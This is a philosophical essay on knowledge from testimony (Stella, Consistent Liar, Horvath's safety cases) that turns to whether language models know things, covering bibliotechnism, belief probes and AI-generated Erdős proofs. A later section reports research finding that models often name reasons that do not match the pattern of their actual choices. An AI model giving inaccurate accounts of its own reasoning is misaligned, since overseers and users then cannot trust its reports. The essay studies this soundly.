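Lackey's best-known argument against Necessity concerns a teacher called Stella, whose story Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella has been a devout Christian since early childhood. She believes in creationism and thinks the theory of evolution is false, but she recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and readily admits that her belief rests on faith. She also thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence best supports and should not impose her religion on her fourth-grade class. She therefore consults reliable sources in the library, writes reliable notes, and tells the children, who believe her, that modern *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*.

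It seems that the children now know this, although Stella does not, because she does not believe it. If so, Necessity is false. One could reply that Stella knows it without believing it, as Radford said of Albert in the history quiz. But Albert had no opposing belief, whereas Stella thinks what she is saying is false.

Carter and Nickel contrast Stella with Ian, an eight-year-old whose father has laryngitis. Ian phones their internet provider and repeats the instructions for fixing the router without understanding them. Defenders of Necessity can say that Ian isn't testifying, because he merely passes on words as an answering machine would. They can't say this about Stella, who understands the theory and presents it with a teacher's authority.

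In Lackey's second case, Consistent Liar, Bertha has a head injury and starts telling lies about the wild animals she sees. Her parents take her to a neurosurgeon, Dr Jones, who finds a lesion in her brain but discovers during the operation that he can't repair it. Instead, he creates another lesion, which makes her misperceive animals in a way that exactly matches her lies. For example, nearly every time she sees a deer, she believes that it is a horse and then lies by saying it was a deer. Dr Jones tells nobody. One day Bertha tells Henry that she saw a deer nearby, and he believes her.

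Lackey thinks Henry learns that there was a deer, because Bertha's statements about animals are reliable even though her beliefs about animals are not. Bertha is like a thermometer that registers five degrees too little but has a scale printed five degrees too high, so anyone who reads it gets the right temperature. Lackey calls her theory the "Statement View" of testimony and the traditional theory the "Belief View".

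Some defenders of Necessity, including Robert Audi and Elizabeth Fricker, reply that hearers in such cases use the speaker's words as a sign of the facts, as a farmer might use his cows' behaviour to predict rain, and so do not really rely on her. Lackey and Graham answer that this misdescribes the hearer. If a man relies on an honest friend, and we replace the friend with Bertha without changing anything in his mind, he must still be relying on the speaker.

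This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether Henry knows that there was a deer. Stella has excellent grounds for what she tells her class, and it is hard to deny that the children learn from her. Bertha has no comparable grounds for saying she saw a deer. Someone who thinks knowledge is success through ability could say that Henry has a true belief mainly because of Dr Jones's surgery, and doubt that this is the right kind of success.

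### Whether somebody earlier must have known

Faulkner accepts that Stella's pupils learn from her, but points out that she got her material from people who did know. On this view, a speaker can pass on what others know, as long as somebody in the chain of speakers and writers knew it. Michael Dummett earlier held that the first person in the chain must know it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* list several philosophers who take this view.

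Graham invented a case that avoids the reply. Mr Jones, another creationist, has developed a sophisticated understanding of the fossil record so that he can teach evolution as his school requires. On a field trip he finds a fossil, correctly works out that it came from an extinct creature, and tells his class that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this, because he thinks the earth is much younger. Nobody has seen the fossil before, so if the children know what he tells them, they are the first to know it.

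Carter and Nickel note that Mr Jones is not a practising scientist, and they offer a case in which practising scientists make the discovery. Three leading physicists belong to a religion that is incompatible with the existence of a certain particle. A religious foundation gives each of them a large unconditional grant, and each sets up a laboratory, expecting to show that the particle doesn't appear. One of them observes it and submits her results to *Nature*. The editors send the paper to the other two, who repeat the experiment and confirm the finding. None of the three believes it. Stella reads the paper and teaches the result in an optional physics course, but she doesn't believe it either.

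Carter and Nickel chose these details to block several replies. The result is new, so Stella could not have learned it from a textbook by somebody who knew it. The school also lets her choose what to teach in this course, so nobody can object, as Audi did to an earlier version, that she would have taught whatever the school required, whether or not it was true.

Burge responds to such cases by saying that the knowledge belongs to the chain as a whole. He compares them to mathematical proofs and scientific explanations that no single person fully controls. This works quite well for the fossil, since palaeontologists know what such fossils show and Mr Jones can see that this is one of them. It works less well for the particle, because each physicist has all the evidence she needs but lacks the belief, and combining several people who lack a belief doesn't produce one. Carter and Nickel also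 suspect that Burge's reply is dogmatic. They ask why human testimony should be different from a scientific instrument that gives its readings in ordinary language, since people can learn from those readings without anyone insisting that the instrument knows anything.

A more modest claim is that somebody in the chain must have had good grounds for the statement, whether or not she believed it. Stephen Wright develops this idea in terms of propositional justification. The physicists have very good reason to believe in the particle, just as Ingrid had good reason to think the neighbourhood dangerous, and Wright thinks this justification can pass to a hearer if the speaker bases her statement on it. Bertha's case is a problem for this proposal.

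Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, considers a similar claim, that somebody in the chain must have had access to a reliable source other than testimony. This claim allows for his own example of René, a philosopher who believes that an evil demon has created the illusion of an external world. René sees a football match clearly over a wall and accurately describes it to a shorter friend, although he doesn't believe that there is a match.

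Horvath thinks even this claim has an exception. In the example, Peter is a perfect informant, who tells people things only if they are true. While sitting in his friend Thomas's living room, he is caused by a cosmic event that happens only once in the history of the universe to say, "Sound waves with frequencies between 20 Hz and 20 kHz occur." Human speech produces such waves, so saying this aloud makes it true. Thomas doesn't notice this, and believes the statement because Peter made it.

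Horvath's argument that Thomas knows it relies on a *safety* theory of knowledge, on which a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong. He states two conditions:

- In all similar situations in which the person forms the same belief in the same way, it is true.
- In all similar situations in which the person forms a different belief in that way, the different belief is true.

Thomas meets the first condition because the statement guarantees its own truth. He meets the second because Peter is otherwise a perfect informant, and the cosmic event is so rare that it could not easily have made Peter say something else. Yet Peter had no source for what he said.

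The second condition is the weak point. An extremely rare cause does not seem to make an utterance any more trustworthy. Thomas also resembles Goldman's Humperdink, because his reason for believing the statement has nothing to do with why it must be true. Horvath recognises that we could conclude instead that the safety theory is wrong, but he thinks that would mean giving up more. In any case, his exception makes little practical difference. He says that in almost all actual cases someone in the chain had access to another source, and that people have mistaken a typical feature of testimony for a necessary one.

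So the claim that the speaker must know is very probably false, and the case of the physicists gives good reason to think that nobody in the chain has to know either. The claim that somebody must have had good grounds is much better supported. It fits the cases of Stella, Mr Jones, the physicists and René, and in the supposed counterexamples it is doubtful whether the hearer knows.

Greco's distinction also survives, because he never held that all knowledge from testimony is transmitted. He could say that Stella distributes the biologists' knowledge to her fourth-grade class even though she lacks it herself. Her physics students would then be generating new knowledge, since nobody before them had it. But it is awkward that two ordinary school lessons would differ in kind because of what some physicists privately believed.

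### Why understanding is harder to pass on

A mother tells her six-year-old daughter that the lights went out because a transformer failed. The girl can repeat the explanation, but she can't say whether the neighbours have lost their power too. Many philosophers would say that she knows, in some thin sense, why the lights went out, but doesn't understand why. Alison Hills holds that understanding why something happened involves abilities, such as explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. If understanding includes this kind of know-how, we shouldn't expect people to acquire it just by believing what they hear.

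Greco thinks that telling can still transmit understanding. He follows Aristotle in treating understanding as knowledge of causes, and he counts as a cause anything that something else depends on. A house might have burned down because there was an explosion, because it was made of wood, and because its owner wanted the insurance money. Understanding the fire means knowing how it fits into a system of such dependencies. A teacher can tell her students about these dependencies, so a series of history lectures, or a biology course with no laboratory work, can transmit understanding if it is systematic enough.

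Greco explains the contrary intuition by saying that good teaching aims at more than this. Chemistry students do experiments mainly to learn how to run them, so that they can eventually generate knowledge themselves. If the main purpose were to find out the results, it would always be better to do more experiments.

This is a good argument against the idea that people can understand only what they have found out for themselves. But a student might believe everything in the lectures and still be unable to reason with it, like the Tortoise with his growing list of premises. Greco can say that such a student knows the causes but lacks a further skill, while Hills would say that the student doesn't yet understand. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "understand". Both could agree that the effect of an explanation depends on the hearer. A doctor can use the reason behind the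 tetracycline rule, whereas someone with no medical training may only be able to repeat it.

### Learning from a machine

Suppose someone asks a language model where Koraku-en is and believes its answer, "Okayama". If Necessity were true, she could learn this only if the model knew it, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can know anything. Faulkner's version is easier to satisfy, because many people who knew where the garden is have written about it, and their texts may well have been in the training data. But a model can also produce a true sentence that nobody has written, in which case there may be no earlier speaker who knew it.

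If knowledge depends on the reliability of the statement, the user may come to know something that the model does not. Graham's view is even more permissive than Lackey's, because it requires only that the hearer's *understanding* of the words be a reliable guide to the facts. Carter and Nickel point out that on his view even wind in the trees could convey knowledge, if it happened to sound like a statement and would not have sounded that way unless the statement were true. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that for a reliabilist, AI systems can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as they reliably track it.

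However, a model may be reliable about some things and not others. The two LLMpedia entries on the garden give the same location but name different designers. Even if one of them is right about the designer, a reader who happened to open that entry has not learned who designed the garden, since the same model could easily have produced a different name. She may still have learned from it that the garden is in Okayama. This is the generality problem again, because her belief could count as the product of the model's answers in general, its answers about gardens, or its answers about where gardens are. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, add that users may not know when a system has gone from a task it does well to one at which it fails.

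Philosophers also disagree about whether a model's output is testimony or more like an instrument reading. This affects what a user needs to be justified in believing it. If Burge is right about testimony and his account extends to machines, she may accept an answer unless she has reason to doubt it. If the output is more like an instrument reading, she plausibly needs some reason to think the model works.

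The main argument against calling a chatbot's output testimony is that people who tell us things mean to inform us, and we can blame them if they lie, whereas a fuel gauge that gives a false reading is merely broken. Marchal and colleagues cite Freiman and Miller, among others, for the claim that AI systems lack the justified beliefs and communicative intentions that humans have. But a chatbot also differs considerably from a fuel gauge. A gauge shows a single quantity, and someone who knows it works has little reason to examine each reading, while a chatbot produces sentences about almost anything, and the user has to consider the content of each one.

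One option is to give AI output its own category, for statements that a machine generates without a person's direct involvement and that seem to the user like a human's. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends a notion of "technological testimony" that does not take human speakers as the standard. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds problems with both usual categories and proposes a classification that doesn't depend on the properties of the AI. That seems sensible, because one person may simply believe an answer while another treats the same answer as a suggestion to look up.

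Karnatak and colleagues ask when a user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output, without attributing beliefs to the system. They argue that a high rate of correct answers is not enough, and that the system should also make its limits clear, let users inspect and challenge the basis of its answers, and take users' own knowledge into account. Two people might accept the same correct answer, one because she has examined the evidence for it and the other because the program sounds confident. A strict reliabilist could say that both know, provided the answers are reliable. But the second user is in much the same position as Norman, the clairvoyant, so BonJour would say her belief is unjustified.

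Greco's distinction suggests that the right standard depends on who has already checked the source. If a hospital has carefully tested a system's answers about drug doses and monitors its mistakes, its nurses may be able to rely on the system much as they rely on a colleague. Someone who asks the same question of a chatbot that nobody has tested for this purpose is more like the customer in the car showroom, and needs evidence of her own.

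## Whether a language model holds knowledge or only passes it on

A nurse can learn a dose from a printed handbook, although the handbook knows nothing. If language models are like handbooks in this respect, people can learn from them without anyone having to decide whether a machine can know things. Many researchers think the comparison is roughly right, but others think it is becoming hard to explain what models do without saying they have something like beliefs of their own.

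### Libraries and markets

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, argues that a language model is a *cultural technology*, like writing, print or a library. Such technologies give people access to what others have found out. Ideas can't pass directly from one mind to another, so people have to express them through speech, diagrams, demonstrations or some other outward form. Shalizi (2025), a statistician who has developed Gopnik's idea, calls a technology cultural if it changes how ideas are passed on in this way. He thinks language models do, and regards them as a new form of information retrieval rather than as minds.

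In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy contrast passing on what others have discovered with finding out the truth for oneself. In one of their tests, children, adults and language models had to choose something to draw a circle with when they had no compass. A ruler is associated with compasses but would not help, while a teapot with a round base would work, though few people associate teapots with geometry. The models chose the useful object less often than the children did, but those models are several generations old. The teapot solution has been published, so a current model could give the right answer by imitation, and its success would not count against Gopnik's view.

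Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also compare large models with market prices. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if none of them has heard about the flood. The price summarises what many people know and want, but nobody could work out from it what each of them knew. Farrell and colleagues think a large model similarly summarises a huge body of human writing, but people can also query it and have it rearrange what it contains. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and the chatbot's apparent personality is a storytelling device, like Peter Rabbit's.

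Comparing models to markets allows for more novelty than comparing them to libraries. A library contains only what authors have put into it, whereas a market can arrive at a price that no buyer or seller had in mind. Farrell and colleagues expect that models could likewise reveal patterns in human culture that no individual has noticed, so their view does not imply that models only repeat what people have written. They do deny that large models are agents, which perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it in the light of evidence and set themselves new goals. *AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement of the view, calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

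Some of the best evidence for the view comes from models' mistakes. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. If the doors were made of glass, the contestant should just point at the car, but a program that relied on the many published discussions of the puzzle might still recommend switching. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) calls this failure *overshadowing*, in which an established body of writing becomes so dominant that models do not respond to small changes in a question that make the old answer nonsensical. The paper also reports that a panel of models and a panel of people responded very differently to a newly invented version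 of the puzzle, and concludes that the intelligence is in the humans.

However, the same paper predicts that models will soon match people on the new version. If that happens because people have discussed the new version in print, a supporter of Gopnik can again call it transmission. So puzzles that people can already solve are a poor test of the view, because a correct answer may always have come from somebody else.

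### How a new sentence can inherit its meaning

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald use the term *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models are cultural technologies and not agents. They first defend this view against an obvious objection. A photocopy of a biography has meaning because the biographer's words did, but language models often produce sentences nobody has written before, and these can't be copies of anything.

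Lederman and Mahowald distinguish *basic* from *derivative* meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare" to refer to the poet, her word has basic meaning. The same word in a later printed copy has derivative meaning, because a causal chain links it to what she wrote. Nobody has to supervise this chain. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the words on the copy still refer to Shakespeare. By definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning, so a bibliotechnist has to say that any meaning in a model's output is derivative.

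To show how this could be true of new sentences, Lederman and Mahowald start with a simple program that copies single words at random from human texts. Each word inherits its meaning from the text it came from. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think this is no more a meaningful sentence than the same marks blown into sand by the wind, because the words came out in this order purely by accident.

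A slightly better program takes a sentence written by a person and replaces any name in it with another name. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has thought it before, but it seems meaningful. The name gets its meaning from one text, and the sentence's structure comes from another.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a new sentence can have derivative meaning if the program that produces it is sensitive to the right feature of its source texts. As a rough test, they ask whether the program's output would reliably have that feature when the source texts have it and lack it when they do not. They suggest that the feature is intelligibility rather than grammar alone, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Language models overwhelmingly produce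 intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

This answers the objection without attributing thoughts to the model, but it explains meaning, not truth. "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is as intelligible as the correct sentence, so a program sensitive only to whether its sources are intelligible would be no more likely to produce one than the other.

### Who is Marion Starlight?

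Lederman and Mahowald then raise a harder problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. The model described one "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably no text in the training data uses it for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that data.

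In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it, and uses those names to describe the picture. The training data could not refer to these parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald expect models to manage this task, but say more work is needed to establish how reliably models do it.

A bibliotechnist might look for a human whose intentions give the name its reference. That could be one of the people who score a model's answers during training, but Lederman and Mahowald think that models trained without such feedback can also produce meaningful text, and they conjecture that those models could do the naming task too. The developers might have intended the model's words to be meaningful, as the maker of a thermometer intends any reading to stand for a temperature, even one nobody has ever thought about. But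 then two identical models could differ in whether their output means anything, if one team built theirs as a chatbot and another built theirs only to measure how probable sentences are. The user who asks for the name may intend it to refer to somebody, but a program that generates prompts at random could make the same request, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.

The remaining option is that the reader supplies the meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option for bibliotechnists, but they object that a reader can understand marks made by the wind equally well, and those marks mean nothing. I think a bibliotechnist can answer this by combining the reader's role with the earlier account of inherited meaning. The words "Committee of Public Safety" and "Thermidorian Reaction" inherit their reference from human texts, and together with the rest of the description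 they pick out Robespierre. "Marion Starlight" could get its reference from the words around it. Marks in the sand can't work this way, because none of them inherits any meaning.

Software that conceals people's names raises a similar question. Suppose a court uses a program that replaces each witness's name with a code, so that "Witness 7" refers to Anna Schmidt. Nobody chose that code for her, and few people would say the program intended it to refer to her. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that the court intended the codes to refer to witnesses, and that their examples do not depend on any such intention. But the software shows that a new name for a particular person can come from something that was not thinking of that person.

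Lederman and Mahowald mainly object that such replies complicate bibliotechnism when a simpler explanation is available, namely that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explains what the model wrote and predicts how it would answer further questions about her, such as where she was born.

Whether a good explanation of this kind shows that the model *has* intentions depends on what intentions are. According to *interpretationism*, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and predicts much more about what apples would do in other circumstances. But when a woman buys a coffee, an explanation in terms of her cells would be far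 more complicated than saying that she wants coffee, and would gain too little accuracy to make up for it.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs and intentions, though they do not claim to have shown that interpretationism is true. They add that some other theories, which identify mental states by what they do, also support this conclusion. But someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, or a particular kind of internal structure, has much less reason to change her mind. Even an interpretationist should want to know how the model answers the further questions. One detail in its description, a famous pamphlet that advocated the rights of the third estate, fits the Abbé Sieyès better than Robespierre, although Sieyès survived the Revolution. If the model gave Robespierre's birthplace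 on one occasion and Sieyès's on another, the claim that it had one of them in mind would explain very little.

### Attributing knowledge from the outside

The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a way of attributing knowledge to machines in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). He thought that we can describe a computer at several levels, from its circuits up to the symbols its programs manipulate, and that above these is a *knowledge level*, where we describe a system only by its goals, the actions open to it and what it knows. We predict its behaviour by assuming that it will choose an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. For Newell, knowledge is whatever we have to attribute to a system for such predictions to work.

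For example, someone playing against a chess program may predict that it will take her rook because it knows that the rook is undefended. She doesn't need to know how the program stores the position. John McCarthy, another pioneer of AI, made a similar proposal in 1979, which Lederman and Mahowald quote. He thought that attributing beliefs or knowledge to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. It is therefore more useful for a program whose workings we can't follow than for a thermostat.

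Knowledge in Newell's sense does not depend on how the system acquired it. This makes the concept convenient for engineers, but it differs from the knowledge Goldman and Gettier wrote about. A man who feels sure of a lucky guess will act on it just as someone who knows the answer would, so a description at the knowledge level treats them alike. What Newell calls knowledge is therefore closer to what epistemologists call belief. Even if we can explain a model's answers by saying that it knows where Koraku-en is, we still have to ask whether it is right by luck.

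Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, make a more cautious proposal. They grant language models *instrumental* knowledge, defined by what a system can do, and ask how it relates to the *worldly* knowledge that people have. In their view, a model's appropriate answers are evidence that it has inferred the structure of the task, which may reflect how the world works. A model might be able to give directions from Okayama Castle to the garden merely because it has absorbed sentences from guidebooks. But if it can also work out a detour when one of the city's bridges is closed, it probably has something more like a map of the city.

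Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object that this treats language models as agents, when they are only models. A chart matches the structure of a coast, but we say that the sailor reading it, not the chart, knows where the rocks are. The objection is fair against anyone who infers knowledge from structure alone, but it is less convincing as a general argument, because a system can both contain a model and use it. A self-steering boat that uses a stored chart to avoid the rocks is doing part of the sailor's job. Pointing out that the chart is only a model doesn't settle whether the boat as a whole knows where the rocks are.

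Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes like this to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. That seems right, and it suggests that no single experiment will settle these disputes. But experiments can show whether a model has internal states that behave as beliefs should, and most sides would consider that relevant.

### Whether a model's apparent beliefs are stable

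The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed conditions for attributing beliefs to a language model, which *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) lists as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the states we call beliefs should tend to be true, fit together logically and work the same way across subjects, and the model must use them to produce its answers. The conditions are stricter than interpretationism, because they concern what happens inside the model as well as how it behaves.

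Researchers often look for such states with a *probe*. While a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden representations. A probe is a small separate program trained on labelled examples to read something from these numbers, such as whether the sentence is true. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. They treat these three groups as statements the model believes, disbelieves and suspends judgment about.

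They wanted to measure how well a belief holds up alongside everything else the model accepts or leaves open. Suppose a model gives equally strong support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but has not ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Then its belief about Oslo is more fragile. For each believed statement P, they took every other statement x that the model does not disbelieve, and applied a probe to the model's representation of "Given x, P". The stability of P is

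γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x),

where Pr(P | x) is the probe's estimate of how likely the model takes P to be, given x. The threshold t is the lowest probability of truth that the probe gives to any statement it counts as a belief. If the model does not disbelieve 200 other statements, and P stays above the threshold with 176 of them, then γ(P) is 0.88.

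Dies and colleagues applied this to 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for which drugs treat which conditions. How strongly a model supported a statement on its own explained less than half of the variation in stability. The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but small adjustments were usually enough to make them so.

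They also repeatedly challenged the models in conversation. Among beliefs with the same initial probability, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3 percent). So the probe seems to measure something that affects how a model behaves.

These results count against the claim by Farrell and colleagues that large models have no conception of truth and falsity, at least if this means that nothing inside a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones. But they do not establish that models have beliefs. Dies and colleagues adapt a theory of belief and assume that the probe's categories correspond to belief and disbelief. They found that different models tend to be unusually stable or fragile on the same statements, but they acknowledge that this could be due to the statements themselves or to the shared method of measuring them. And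 a link between low stability and changes in a model's answers is not evidence that the model *uses* the states the probe detects. To show that, an experimenter would have to alter those states directly and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

Freedman and Toni approached the question of use differently, by comparing a model's choices with the reasons it gave for them. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each described as low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to choose the drug that would best improve patients' outcomes over five years and name the attribute that mattered most.

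From 400 such problems for each subject, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute. They then used the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

to predict its choices on 100 new ones. Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, each d is the difference between the options on one attribute, each β is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option comes first. Suppose β₀ is zero, and a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.2, adherence 0.6 and safety 0.5. The first drug is two levels better on efficacy and one level better on adherence, but two levels worse on safety, and the drugs are equally durable. The total is 2.4 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 2.0, which gives the first drug a probability of about 0.88. Efficacy contributes most to this, so if the model chooses the first drug and names adherence as its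 reason, its explanation does not match the pattern of its choices.

Across three subjects and eight model settings, the formula predicted the model's choice 80.4 percent of the time, but the attribute the model named matched the one the formula picked out only 61 percent of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, models almost never named it. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-14B named the matching attribute more often when they reasoned longer before answering. Ministral-3-14B did so less often, though the formula also predicted its choices less well in that setting.

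Freedman and Toni call the result "superficial belief", because the models choose as if they had consistent priorities but can only partly report what these are. Since the formula is only a reconstruction, some of the mismatches may be errors in the formula rather than in the model's reports. People are also often wrong about why they chose something, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. But the result weakens the case for finding out what a model believes by asking it.

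The evidence on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions is therefore mixed. Probes find states that are fairly accurate and nearly coherent. Whether these states work uniformly is less clear, since Dies and colleagues set a separate threshold for each subject, and whether models use them is the least clear. These experiments also used fairly small models, so they can't show how stable the beliefs of the largest current models are, if those models have beliefs.

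### Solving problems that nobody had solved

If a model produces a correct answer that nobody has ever found, it can't just be passing that answer on. Mathematics gives the clearest examples, because it is relatively easy to check whether a proof is correct and whether anyone has published it before. But in October 2025, OpenAI's vice president of science mistakenly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains an online database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. The vice president deleted his post (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

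In Greco's terms, GPT-5 had distributed knowledge, as a good librarian does, from some mathematicians who already had it to others who lacked it, including the person who kept the list. This is useful, and someone who regards models as cultural technologies would expect it.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had produced proofs for ten problems on which, it said, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Bloom called these results "big news", although none had yet been peer reviewed. In September OpenAI reported further results in fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography, and Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

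OpenAI said that each of the ten proofs cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Astra's ability would be remarkable if it solved ten problems out of ten but much more limited if it solved ten out of a thousand, though the ten proofs would be just as new in either case.

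Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore gave models a fixed list of problems. Bloom chose 68 for their difficulty and mathematical interest from the 652 that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It works without human help and gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They tested five systems, one of which, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent.

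This is a low score on a very demanding test. Epoch AI, which runs the test, notes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that models must write their proofs in Lean as well as find them, so a model might find an argument and still fail. By late October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, but that figure includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not a newer score for Astra. Epoch also reports that the training data of every model it had tested ended before the first of these solutions appeared, so Astra could not have learned its two solutions in training.

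So the claim that language models only pass on what people have written is false if it means that they never produce new and correct results. The market comparison is more defensible, because Farrell and colleagues always allowed for new results. They could say that a proof was implicit in the mathematical literature, as a price is implicit in what buyers and sellers want, and that the model made it explicit. But human mathematicians also build on published results, and we don't usually say that they only pass on their predecessors' work.

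Lederman and Mahowald's account of inherited meaning can explain why a new proof is intelligible, but not why its steps follow from one another, since an incorrect proof can be just as intelligible as a correct one. A bibliotechnist could say that the model is also sensitive to whether arguments in its training data are valid, and has inherited this feature too. But then the model has taken from its sources a way of reasoning that it can apply to new questions, which is much closer to Ryle's knowing how than to the contents of a library. Automatic checks during training also reward correct answers whether or not they resemble anything people have written. And a model that tries steps and discards those that Lean rejects follows something like Popper's cycle of proposing solutions and eliminating errors.

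### Whether the model knows what it has proved

Producing a new proof is not the same as knowing that a theorem is true. The computer in Popper's example printed logarithms that nobody had calculated, and few people would say that it knew them. Popper would call the new proof objective knowledge whether or not the machine knows that the theorem is true.

On the traditional analysis, the model knows the theorem only if it believes it, which brings back the difficulties about belief. Setting those aside, the model meets the other requirements fairly well. Unlike William with his coin, it did not get the right answer by luck, because a random string of symbols has almost no chance of being a valid proof. Sosa and Greco could say that it succeeded through competence, if they accepted that a program can have competence.

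Under Goldman's reliabilism, a process that succeeds only 3 percent of the time can still be reliable. Goldman was concerned with how often a process produces false beliefs, and failing to find a proof is not the same as believing something false. A mathematician who announces a result once in ten years, and is always right, is very reliable. The model's reliability depends on how often it is wrong when it takes itself to have succeeded, which the score does not measure. It may also depend on whether we count Lean as part of the process, which is another instance of the generality problem.

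It is also unclear what the knower would be. Working on a problem does not by itself change a model's weights. While Astra is working, it can use its notes and partial results because they are part of the text it is processing. A later conversation with the same model starts without them, and it will not contain the proof unless somebody supplies it or the model finds it again.

Someone who thinks knowledge is an ability could say that the system knew the theorem during the run, when it could answer questions about the proof, repair a faulty step and draw further conclusions. Yudkowsky's test suggests that the model also knows the theorem after the run if it could find the proof again, since it can then regenerate what it lost. But by that standard a good mathematician would already know every theorem she could prove, including those she has never thought about. It seems better to say that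 between runs the model can find the proof, and that if anyone knows the theorem, it is the people who have read it.

OpenAI published its ten proofs with an account of how each came about, also generated by a model and based on reasoning that OpenAI has not released. Freedman and Toni's results give some reason for caution, since the models they tested often gave a reason that did not match the pattern of their choices. Those models were much smaller and were doing a very different task, so OpenAI's accounts may well be accurate. But a proof can be correct even if the account of its discovery is wrong, and a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true needs only the proof.

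## When a claim can be judged without knowing its origin

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. A patient who hears that a new drug works usually can't test it himself, so he has good reason to ask who made the claim.

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone came to think of a claim (the *context of discovery*) from the reasons for accepting it (the *context of justification*). *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) traces the distinction back at least to Hans Reichenbach (*Experience and Prediction*, 1938). Popper drew it too. Suppose a chemist gets the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream. The dream might interest a psychologist, but other chemists will ask whether the structure explains how the substance behaves. Their reasons would support the claim itself, so even a good case for the structure would not justify the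 chemist's own belief if he still held it only because of the dream.

### When the origin of a claim is evidence

Rejecting the structure merely because it came from a dream would be the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of treating a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true. It is also a fallacy to accept a claim merely because it came from a genius.

A claim's origin is often good evidence of whether it is true. If an archivist finds an unsigned letter about the date of a treaty and has no other evidence, she is right to ask who wrote it. It is also reasonable to trust a health story less after learning that it came from a tabloid. Using origin this way is a mistake only if someone treats it as conclusive or keeps relying on it after better evidence becomes available.

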